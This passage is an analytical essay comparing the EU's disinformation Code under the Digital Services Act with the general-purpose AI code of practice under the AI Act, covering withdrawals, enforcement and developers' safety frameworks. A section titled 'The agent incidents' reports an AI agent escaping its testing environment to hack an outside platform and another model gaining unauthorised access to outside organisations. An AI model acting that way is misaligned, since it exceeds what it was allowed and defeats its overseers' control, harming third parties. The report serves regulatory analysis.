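In June 2025, Google announced that it would remove the fact-check snippet from its search results. The snippet let people see a fact-checker's verdict on a claim without leaving the results page. EFCSN's *Report September 2025* (2025) called the announcement "quiet" and presented it as typical of the platforms' retreat.

Google did not break a commitment, because it had withdrawn Search from the fact-checking chapter five months earlier. The Code would not gain legal force until July anyway. An auditor can now consider the change only under Article 35.

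The removal also helps to explain Google's withdrawal. If Google had only feared the audit, it would not have needed to stop showing fact-checks, so it probably saw little value in them, objected to having them in Search, or wanted to save the cost of maintaining the feature.

Meta appears to have kept working with fact-checkers in Europe. According to its report for the second half of 2025, it still bases part of its advertising rules on their ratings. In August 2026, the news agency AFP disclosed that Meta, Google and TikTok were paying it and other media outlets for work against disinformation, but did not specify which countries or services the payments covered. A company can fund fact-checkers without showing their work to users, as Google does with its search engine.

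The future of Meta's European programme is less certain. In September 2026, EU DisinfoLab's *Disinfo Update* (2026) described Meta's expansion of Community Notes as "under scrutiny". Adding notes alongside fact-checks would not breach the Code, but if Meta replaced its EU fact-checkers with notes, it would risk a negative audit unless it first dropped the commitments it has kept.

EFCSN still considers the Code "fit for purpose" and the most comprehensive plan platforms have for meeting their DSA obligations on disinformation. But it objects that companies can unsubscribe from the parts that matter most to fact-checkers, an objection that is hard to dismiss after what happened to the snippet.

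### The Ceuta border crisis

On 30 and 31 July 2026, some 72,000 people entered Ceuta, a Spanish territory on the North African coast, after a rumour spread on social media that its border with Morocco was open. Spanish authorities said 80 people had died in the crossings, according to an AFP report carried by BSS, *EU tells Meta, TikTok to boost monitoring, fact-checking* (2026). Later coverage put the death toll at nearly 100.

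The Commission held talks with Meta and TikTok on 7 August. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, called on platforms to act decisively, increase their monitoring and work more closely with fact-checkers. In AFP's account, she did not refer to the Code.

Within days, Meta and TikTok had agreed to set up an "ad-hoc escalation and cooperation mechanism with fact-checkers", which they could activate when a situation worsened. They also agreed to ban content linked to people smuggling and to block problematic posts or show them to fewer people. Stanciuc (2026), in *Meta and TikTok agree to fact-check border content after Ceuta tragedy*, stresses that the companies made these promises voluntarily, though in the context of the DSA. The Commission and Europol, the EU's police agency, were by then speaking to both companies every day.

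The Code already contained much of what this agreement required. Meta and TikTok had kept commitments to cooperate with fact-checkers, and in February 2025 the Commission and the Board had asked signatories to extend the Rapid Response System from elections to crises. The need for an "ad-hoc" mechanism 18 months later suggests either that the signatories had not extended the system in a usable form or that officials did not think it was enough. In early September, EU DisinfoLab described the DSA's crisis response as "patchy".

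The agreement also covered only the two large companies that had kept commitments on fact-checking. The rumour may have spread most widely on their services. But it would also have been awkward to ask Google for the same promise about YouTube, since Google had told the Commission in writing that fact-checks did not suit its services, or to ask X, which had left the Code.

Some of the material would have been hard to handle under any system. One clip was genuine footage that a Spanish news outlet had filmed to show the pressures of migration. Other people reused it without that context to encourage people to attempt the crossing. A fact-checker could at least have explained where it came from.

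The agreement gives some support to critics who say that "voluntary" commitments conceal official pressure. Advertising a smuggling service is a crime, but repeating a rumour about an open border is usually legal. The companies agreed to restrict "problematic" posts while in daily contact with the authority that can fine them. However, the danger to life gave the Commission an unusually strong reason to intervene. It would have been easier to judge whether the companies restricted too much if they had followed an established procedure with public reporting, which the Code was supposed to provide.

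### New election guidelines and the Democracy Shield

The Commission has used the Code more openly in its guidance on elections. In 2024 it issued guidelines under Article 35 on how very large platforms should assess and reduce risks to elections. On 10 November 2026 it published a draft revision, which it said built on two years of experience under the DSA and the Code. *Commission invites views on draft revised election guidelines under Digital Services Act* lists proposals to deter manipulation, make recommendation systems safer, respond to advances in AI and better protect political candidates.

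The guidelines could extend what the Commission has learned from the Code to companies that have not signed it. They are addressed to every very large platform, including X, and platforms cannot opt out of individual sections. They are not binding, but the Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors suggest that non-binding guidance can still have considerable influence. Scott and Jahangir found that in 2026 most companies compared their child protection measures with those guidelines in their risk assessments. Meta wrote that it had "fully integrated" them.

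Relying on guidelines has drawbacks. Platforms, fact-checkers and campaign groups negotiated the Code over a year, whereas the Commission gave the public 13 days to comment on its draft revision of the guidelines. The consultation closed on 23 November, six days before elections in Spain that, according to EU DisinfoLab, were already a target of Russian interference. The revision therefore came too late for that vote and was still a draft in early December.

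The European Democracy Shield, a Commission plan from November 2025 for protecting elections and public debate, is more loosely connected to the Code. Its main new body, the European Centre for Democratic Resilience, began work in February 2026. In September the centre started a platform for cooperation with EDMO, which sits on the Code's Task-force, and EFCSN, which is a signatory. Projects under way include an EU "blueprint" for countering disinformation and foreign interference, and an election handbook is planned (The Brussels Times, *EU takes aim at disinformation as new network bridges research and policy*, 2026). The centre may improve coordination between groups that work on the Code, but it does not add to what platforms must do under it.

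### Cases against companies that signed

The Commission has become much more active under the DSA since it fined X in December 2025. For example, it has fined the Chinese marketplace AliExpress €550 million in a case about illegal, unsafe and counterfeit products. *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026), a review for the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, describes the Commission as testing companies' risk assessments. The review focuses on children's safety and addictive design.

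In November and early December 2026, the Commission took three steps against companies that have signed the Code:

- **TikTok's feed.** In preliminary findings reported on 6 November, the Commission told TikTok to change its "For You" feed. Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026) refers to the way the feed can draw users deeper into one kind of content.
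- **Meta's reporting tools.** On 30 November the Commission made commitments from Meta legally binding. Facebook and Instagram must make it easier for users to report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions, and have four months to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*.
- **Scam ads on Facebook and Instagram.** On 3 December the Commission preliminarily found that Meta had failed to assess and reduce the risk from fraudulent advertising.

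The Commission did not mention the Code in its announcements of the two Meta cases. The Code may still have played a part, because the announcements are short summaries and the Commission keeps most of its evidence confidential. The reporting tools also have little to do with disinformation. The scam case is more revealing, because it concerns the articles for which the Code is supposed to serve as a benchmark.

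*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes millions of deceptive ads that people in the EU saw billions of times. Some used AI-generated or manipulated images of public figures to promote false investment opportunities. The European Commission believes Meta did not properly assess these tactics or adopt adequate measures to detect the fake accounts that posted such ads in bulk. It also criticises Meta for failing to learn from experience, since the risk had remained largely unchanged over the company's first four annual risk assessments.

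The Code covers fake accounts, malicious deepfakes and the review of ads, although it excludes ordinary misleading advertising from its definition of disinformation. The Commission now wants more than the Code requires on at least one point. It suggests that Meta verify who is behind the ads people see, whereas the Code's identity checks apply only to sponsors of political and issue ads. A platform could therefore meet the Code's advertising commitments and fall short of Article 35.

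The evidence also came largely from sources other than reports and audits under the Code. The Commission cites public external evidence, internal responses, Meta's answers to its questions, and complaints passed on by the Irish, Czech and Austrian regulators. "Public external evidence" could include audits or reports under the Code, but the Commission names neither. It relied on Meta's own risk assessments, much as it had used X's in its case against X, so it could probably use a platform's reports under the Code in the same way.

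The case suggests that officials are prepared to judge whether a platform's Article 35 measures are adequate, which they have not yet done for disinformation on X. Scams are an easier subject, however, because they are illegal, their victims lose measurable sums of money, and few people would defend a fraudulent ad as political speech.

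## The same route for AI developers' safety frameworks

In 2023, while platforms were writing their first reports under the 2022 Code, the companies that build the most capable AI models began to publish their own safety commitments, which no law required. Anthropic released its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI released a first version of its Preparedness Framework in December. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework followed in May 2024.

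In these safety frameworks, the developer sets a threshold for each dangerous capability, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and states what safeguards it will apply once a model crosses that threshold. Each developer chose its own thresholds and judged its own compliance.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, promised to publish such frameworks by February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they set themselves. Like the 2018 Code, these commitments gave companies a common outline for their policies but appointed nobody to check them.

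### How the frameworks became part of a code

The AI Act became law in the summer of 2024. Under Article 55, developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" must evaluate those models, "assess and mitigate" the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The duties are about as general as those in the DSA. Article 55 does not say which tests to run or when a risk is low enough.

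Article 56 left such details to codes of practice. It required the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, to take "international approaches" into account, and the Seoul commitments were the most obvious example.

The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting, whereas in 2018 it had asked the companies to draft the disinformation code. The experts state in the European Commission's safety chapter that they had nine months for the work. Developers, academics, campaigners and national authorities commented on successive drafts, and developers lobbied to soften them. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had 16 commitments for models with systemic risk, and the final text has ten. The lower number is weak evidence that the lobbying worked, because the drafters merged several commitments, including the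 one on outside evaluators, into others.

The AI Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the general-purpose AI code, which came out on 10 July with separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

### What the safety chapter requires

The safety chapter applies only to the few companies whose models fall under Article 55. It turns the developers' frameworks into a sequence of steps, with the AI Office as the main reader.

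1. **Write a framework.** The developer describes how it will assess and reduce systemic risks, and gives the AI Office an unredacted copy. It reviews the framework at least once a year and records how and why it changes it.
2. **Identify the risks.** Every signatory must examine four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people on a large scale. It must also look for others.
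3. **Test the model.** The developer runs evaluations and estimates how likely and how severe the harm could be. It must normally bring in independent evaluators as well, with exceptions for models similar to one already shown to be safe and for cases where it cannot find anyone qualified.
4. **Decide whether the risk is acceptable.** The developer sets "systemic risk tiers", which are measurable levels of dangerous capability. At least one must lie above what the model can already do. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must not go ahead until it has reduced it.
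5. **Report.** The developer sends the AI Office a report on each model, normally by the time it puts the model on the EU market. It reports serious incidents within set periods, for example five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

Most of this would have been familiar to a company that already had a framework, but no regulator had previously been entitled to read the unredacted version and ask questions about it.

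The chapter leaves much of the substance to the developer. It requires risk tiers but does not say where to set them, so two companies can accept the same commitment yet tolerate different levels of risk. Platforms have similar freedom under the DSA's audit rules, since each one supplies the benchmarks for its own audit.

The third draft contained no key performance indicators and said not to expect any in the final version. Instead, it "sharpened" the reporting commitments. This was lawful, because Article 56 asks for indicators only "as appropriate", but it was nearly the opposite of the 2022 Code's approach, which attaches a figure to many measures.

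### What a signature is worth

Articles 53 and 55 let developers "rely on codes of practice" to show that they comply with the Act, until the EU publishes a harmonised standard on the subject. A company that follows the standard would then have a presumption of conformity. Developers that use neither a code nor a standard must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses.

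A code therefore provides more than a benchmark but less than a presumption. The law that amended the AI Act in July 2026, known as the AI Omnibus, confirms this. In a recital of the text issued by the Council of the European Union, legislators state that codes under Article 56 "have limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity. The same recital expects developers to be able to rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate. (It cites Article 54(2) for this, a clause about companies' representatives in the EU, and almost certainly means Article 55(2).)

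The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have found the code adequate. The European Commission (2025) said it would focus enforcement on whether signatories adhere to the code, which would make supervision more predictable and less burdensome for them. When the first signatures came in, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. Article 101 provides a legal basis for the smaller fines because it requires the Commission to take commitments under a code into account when setting the amount.

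The AI Omnibus also removed a power that could have made the code much stronger. The original Article 56(6) let the Commission approve a code by an implementing act, a binding decision on how to apply a law, and give it "general validity" across the EU. The Act did not specify what this would have meant for companies that had not signed, and the Commission had not used the power for this code. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version of the law, shows that Article 55 still refers to an "approved" code, though the procedure for approving one no longer exists.

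Under Article 56(9), the Commission may also lay down common rules for the duties in Articles 53 and 55 if it finds a code inadequate, and these rules would bind everyone. The clause sets 2 August 2025 as the deadline for finishing a code but gives no deadline for finding one inadequate, so the Commission could probably still make that finding if the code worked badly.

### Who signed and who refused

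Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) counted 26 companies among the first signatories. In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Some small firms were no longer listed, including Accexible, which the Commission had still named in April. The page gives no reasons, and the departures hardly affect the safety chapter, which matters only to companies with very large models. The absence of DeepSeek and Alibaba, two leading Chinese developers, is more important.

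Meta refused to sign the AI code, saying in July 2025 that it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. Meta had accepted the Seoul commitments a year earlier and published its own safety framework in February 2025, so it was willing to have a framework, but not under the code. By contrast, six months before refusing the AI code, it had kept more of the disinformation Code than any other large company.

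xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, signed only the safety chapter. The Commission notes that xAI must therefore show by "alternative adequate means" that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright. xAI had publicly supported the code's safety provisions and called the copyright provisions an overreach. It belongs to the same group as X, which left the disinformation Code in 2023.

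Companies can still join. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says there is no deadline.

The American government objected to this code, as it had to the EU's rules for platforms. According to Bertuzzi, it accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Meta refused, which shows that a large American company could decline. But the critics' concern about incentives is reasonable, because the Commission has openly promised easier supervision to companies that sign, and Article 55 requires those that don't to prove compliance themselves.

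### Enforcement up to December 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The AI Omnibus entered into force six days earlier, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). It postponed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028, but did not postpone enforcement against developers of general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirms both points. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

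The Commission can demand documents, test models, order a developer to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). In September, a Commission spokesman said it could also restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases. Cornelißen, in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026), calls a recall the Act's most severe measure and considers it new for the Commission to raise the possibility in connection with actual incidents.

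The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, sets more detailed rules. The Commission can ask for a model's source code and its weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. It can ask for any level of access that the developer's employees have, and can have the developer switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. If it appoints outside experts, it must consider whether they have had a contract with the developer in the previous 12 months. It can order urgent interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before opening formal proceedings.

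On 24 August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that they covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, says the requests were less simple than their title, "Simple request for information", suggested. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, he infers that the AI Office expects companies either to have signed the code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". That expectation would make the code the standard even for companies that refused to sign it. The Act requires companies only to meet its own duties by adequate means, so one that refused, such as Meta, could reasonably object to being judged against the chapters.

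#### The agent incidents

The first hard case arose from two incidents in the summer of 2026. An OpenAI agent, a model that can carry out tasks on its own, escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Constantin (2026) writes in *AI must remain under human direction* that both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office, which found them insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the requests to developers covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

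It is unclear whether the Act covers these incidents, a question that Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also raises. Lawyers cited by Constantin argue that the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. The Commission could reply that Article 55 expressly covers risks that may stem from a model's "development". The text supports both readings. The exemption would mean little if every experiment fell under the Act, but an agent that breaks into another company's computers has had effects outside the laboratory.

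The code's safety chapter, which OpenAI and Anthropic both signed, commits signatories to assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release. If the lawyers are right, the two companies have promised more than the Act requires, and the Commission could criticise them for breaking that promise but would struggle to fine them for it. A platform is in the same position if it breaks a commitment in the disinformation Code without breaching the DSA.

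In November the Commission asked both companies for more information on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The Commission can make such requests without opening formal proceedings, and by early December it appeared not to have opened any against a developer or issued a fine.

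### The two codes compared

The Commission's page on the general-purpose AI code does not mention the disinformation Code, and Mätzler, Constantin and Uuk do not compare the two. The comparison below is an inference from the two laws, the texts of the codes and what companies did.

| | Disinformation Code | General-purpose AI code |
|---|---|---|
| **Which came first** | The Code (2018, rewritten in June 2022), then the DSA (October 2022), then recognition (2025) | Developers' own frameworks (from 2023), then the AI Act (2024), then the code (2025) |
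| **Who wrote it** | Platforms and advertisers in 2018, joined by fact-checkers and campaign groups in 2022 | Independent experts appointed by the Commission, with comments from companies and others |
| **Can signatories choose single commitments?** | Yes, measure by measure and service by service | No, they sign whole chapters |
| **What signing proves** | Nothing by itself, though keeping the commitments may count as an appropriate measure against risk | Adherence is a recognised way to demonstrate compliance, without a presumption of conformity |
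| **What non-signatories must show** | That they meet Articles 34 and 35. The Commission may consider an unexplained refusal to take part | "Alternative adequate means of compliance" |
| **Who checks** | Auditors hired by the platform, and the Commission | The AI Office, which can test models or appoint experts to do so |
| **Highest fine** | 6% of worldwide turnover, for breaking the DSA | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the AI Act |
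| **If the code fails** | The Commission can ask signatories to act and can issue guidelines, but cannot impose a replacement | The Commission can impose common rules |

Neither the Digital Services Act nor the AI Act provides a fine for breaking its code as such. The Commission helped create both codes, assesses whether they are good enough and enforces the laws behind them. It also chairs a group of signatories for each code that works out how to apply it, the Task-force for disinformation and the Signatory Taskforce for AI.

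The order of events is the main difference. Platforms had worked under their commitments for years before these gained a legal role, so they knew which ones were burdensome. AI developers signed a text that experts had written for a law already in force, and could compare it only with their own, looser frameworks.

### A fact-checking promise and a weapons threshold

In 2022, Google accepted most of the disinformation Code's fact-checking chapter for YouTube and Search. It withdrew both services from those commitments in January 2025, before anyone could audit its compliance and before the Code gained legal force that July. Google remained bound by Article 35 of the DSA, which does not mention fact-checking.

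Anthropic's threshold for help with weapons developed differently. In its 2023 policy, the company promised stricter safeguards for any model that substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with a search engine or a textbook. This threshold was hard to test. In October 2024, the company rewrote it to cover any model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon and use it.

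Anthropic first applied the safeguards to a released model, Claude Opus 4, in May 2025. It had not established that the model crossed the threshold, but could no longer rule it out. The safeguards included stronger protection against theft of the model and filters against dangerous requests. At that time, only Anthropic's reputation, and perhaps its customers, held it to the promise.

Two months later, the safety chapter made such weapons one of the four risks that every signatory must assess. Anthropic could use its threshold as one of the tiers the chapter requires. It now has to explain the tier to the AI Office, show how it tests whether a model has reached that tier, and describe the safeguards that would then apply. If Anthropic stopped covering these weapons in its framework, it would breach the chapter and very probably Article 55 as well.

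Google could therefore remove a subject from its commitments. Anthropic cannot, but it can still move the threshold. Another developer could set its lowest tier for biological weapons at models that help trained virologists design a new pathogen. It would formally have a tier for the subject, yet would release models without the extra safeguards that Anthropic would consider necessary. The AI Office could argue that the tier is too high to satisfy Article 55, but it would need technical evidence about what level of help is dangerous, and experts disagree about that.

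### Rival precedents

The disinformation Code can be seen as the closest EU precedent because large technology companies wrote their own promises about a risk that is hard to measure, and a law later gave such promises a role in compliance. Two other EU arrangements may be closer.

#### The hate speech code

The hate speech code took the same legal route as the disinformation Code, slightly earlier. Auditors have examined it for longer, so it offers better evidence about how recognition works.

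The hate speech code is nevertheless a weaker guide to AI. Its central promise is to review most reports of illegal hate speech within 24 hours. National law defines what is illegal, and an outside group can test the promise by sending in reports and timing the answers. A developer's promise to keep the risk of a biological attack acceptably low has no such definition or test. The disinformation Code has the same difficulty, because nobody has settled how much disinformation is too much or how to count it.

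X left the disinformation Code but stayed in the hate speech code, perhaps because the hate speech code's demands are narrow and overlap with existing law. xAI may have signed only the safety chapter for a similar reason, though its complaint about copyright is a simpler explanation.

#### Harmonised product standards

In law, the harmonised standard is the stronger alternative. The AI Act is largely built like EU product law, and Articles 53 and 55 make the code a stopgap until standards for general-purpose models exist. Both a code and a standard give companies a detailed way to meet a general duty, and companies may use another way if they can justify it.

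Standards differ from both codes in that European standards bodies write them, usually through committees in which industry is strongly represented, and companies do not sign them. A company therefore does not publicly accept some parts of a standard and decline others, and although it can stop using a standard, it cannot withdraw from it in protest. This makes standards weak evidence of how a company behaves when its own public promises acquire legal weight.

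Standards also depend on tests that most engineers accept. A laboratory can measure whether part of a toy comes off under a given force. Developers can measure how well a model answers questions about viruses, but estimating the likelihood of an attack from that score involves a lot of guesswork. If standards bodies wrote a standard for AI models now, they would probably have to leave much of the judgement to developers, as the code does.

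The claim that the disinformation Code is the closest precedent is therefore only partly right. Product standards are closer in legal design, and will become the better comparison once a standard for these models replaces the AI code. The disinformation Code can show more about how companies behave, including what they promise, report and give up when enforcement approaches. The comparison is still imperfect because each AI developer has its own framework, whereas the platforms shared a single text.

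### Which lessons carry over

#### Trimming promises before they bind

In the months before audits began, platforms dropped almost a third of the measures they had accepted. AI developers could not do this in the same way, because their code has no list of individual commitments to decline. They could instead try to weaken the code's drafts and change their own frameworks before it took effect.

OpenAI changed its framework in April 2025, three months before the code appeared. It stopped tracking persuasion as a capability under the framework and said it would handle the risk through other policies. It also said it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The second change resembles TikTok's condition that it would keep its fact-checking promises only if similar services did the same.

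There is no good evidence that OpenAI made these changes because of the coming code. Revising a framework more than a year old would have been normal anyway, and competition is enough to explain the clause about rivals. OpenAI then signed the code, whose safety chapter includes harmful manipulation as one of its four risks, so it must assess for the EU much of what it had removed from its framework. The safety chapter limits what signatories can drop in a way that the disinformation Code does not.

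Companies are more likely to keep trimming their commitments within the frameworks, by raising tiers, narrowing tests or weakening safeguards. A signatory has to tell the AI Office about such changes and give its reasons. Outsiders may not notice them unless the company publishes the new version in full.

#### Partial signing

The AI Act deals with partial signing better than the DSA, which doesn't make clear where a platform stands if it declines a whole chapter. Under the AI Act, xAI, which signed only the safety chapter, can rely on the code for safety but must prove its compliance on copyright and transparency in another way.

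How much this matters depends on how strictly the Commission assesses "alternative adequate means". Signing will look like a mistake to the companies that did if the Commission accepts a short letter from one that didn't, but if it demands the equivalent of every measure in the code, companies will gain nothing by refusing and the code will hardly be voluntary. Mätzler's account of the first requests suggests that the Commission leans towards the stricter approach, but it covers only what the Commission asked, not how it judged the answers.

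#### Weak reporting

Reports under the disinformation Code were public and followed a common template, so reviewers could show that they were poor. Under the AI code, signatories send the full framework and the report on each model to the AI Office, and publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Some of this secrecy is justified, since a detailed account of how a model helps with weapons could be dangerous. But academics and campaign groups will find it much harder to check these reports than the ones on disinformation.

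The job of checking compliance therefore falls to the AI Office, which has stronger powers than the reviewers of the disinformation Code had. It can demand access to a developer's model, whereas those reviewers could not see a platform's internal data. The Commission also chooses the outside experts it uses, while a very large platform chooses and pays its own auditor.

It is less clear whether the AI Office has enough staff. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, July 2026) reported that its evaluation unit had 36 people. Earlier that year, 40 of the Office's 140 employees worked on AI safety (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). The campaign group Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030 (Lawfare, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). The AI Omnibus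 requires the EU to give the Office "adequate resources" but doesn't specify a number.

Pour Demain and other groups made a related complaint in an open letter in November 2026, which Uuk summarises. They wrote that the most demanding obligations depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. The European Court of Auditors had made much the same criticism of the 2018 Code. The Commission has had the powers to check developers' claims for only four months.

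#### Leaving the code but not the law

X left the disinformation Code but remained subject to the DSA, and the Commission later fined it under that law. Meta likewise has to meet Article 55 of the AI Act for any model with systemic risk, whether or not it signs a code. The consequences of not signing are more definite under the AI Act, because an article requires non-signatories to demonstrate compliance, whereas the DSA mentions refusal only in a recital.

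Other rules apply to Grok regardless of which chapters xAI signed. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) notes that the Commission was already investigating X over Grok under the DSA before it could enforce the AI Act against developers. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has also banned systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent.

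Under the AI Omnibus, when an AI system forms part of a very large platform, the platform's risk assessment, countermeasures and audit under the DSA are the "first point of entry" for assessing the system. The AI Office can still investigate afterwards, but the authorities need the company's agreement to use information obtained under the DSA to enforce the AI Act, or the reverse. A platform could therefore tell its DSA auditor about a dangerous feature and refuse to let the AI Office use the same material, and the Office would then have to ask for it again.

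In the X case, the Commission acted first on the breaches that were probably easier to prove. Enforcement against AI developers may begin the same way, since the AI Office may find it easier to act against a developer that reports an incident late or withholds documents than against one that sets its risk tiers too high. Its first questions about the agent incidents are about what happened and what the companies changed afterwards, and most have factual answers.

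Concern for free expression, which made the Commission cautious about disinformation, should be a smaller obstacle for most of the safety chapter, because few people would defend instructions for making nerve gas as political speech. Harmful manipulation is the exception, because a model that writes persuasive messages for millions of voters may produce nothing illegal. If the AI Office asked a developer to limit such messages, it would face many of the objections critics have raised against the disinformation Code.
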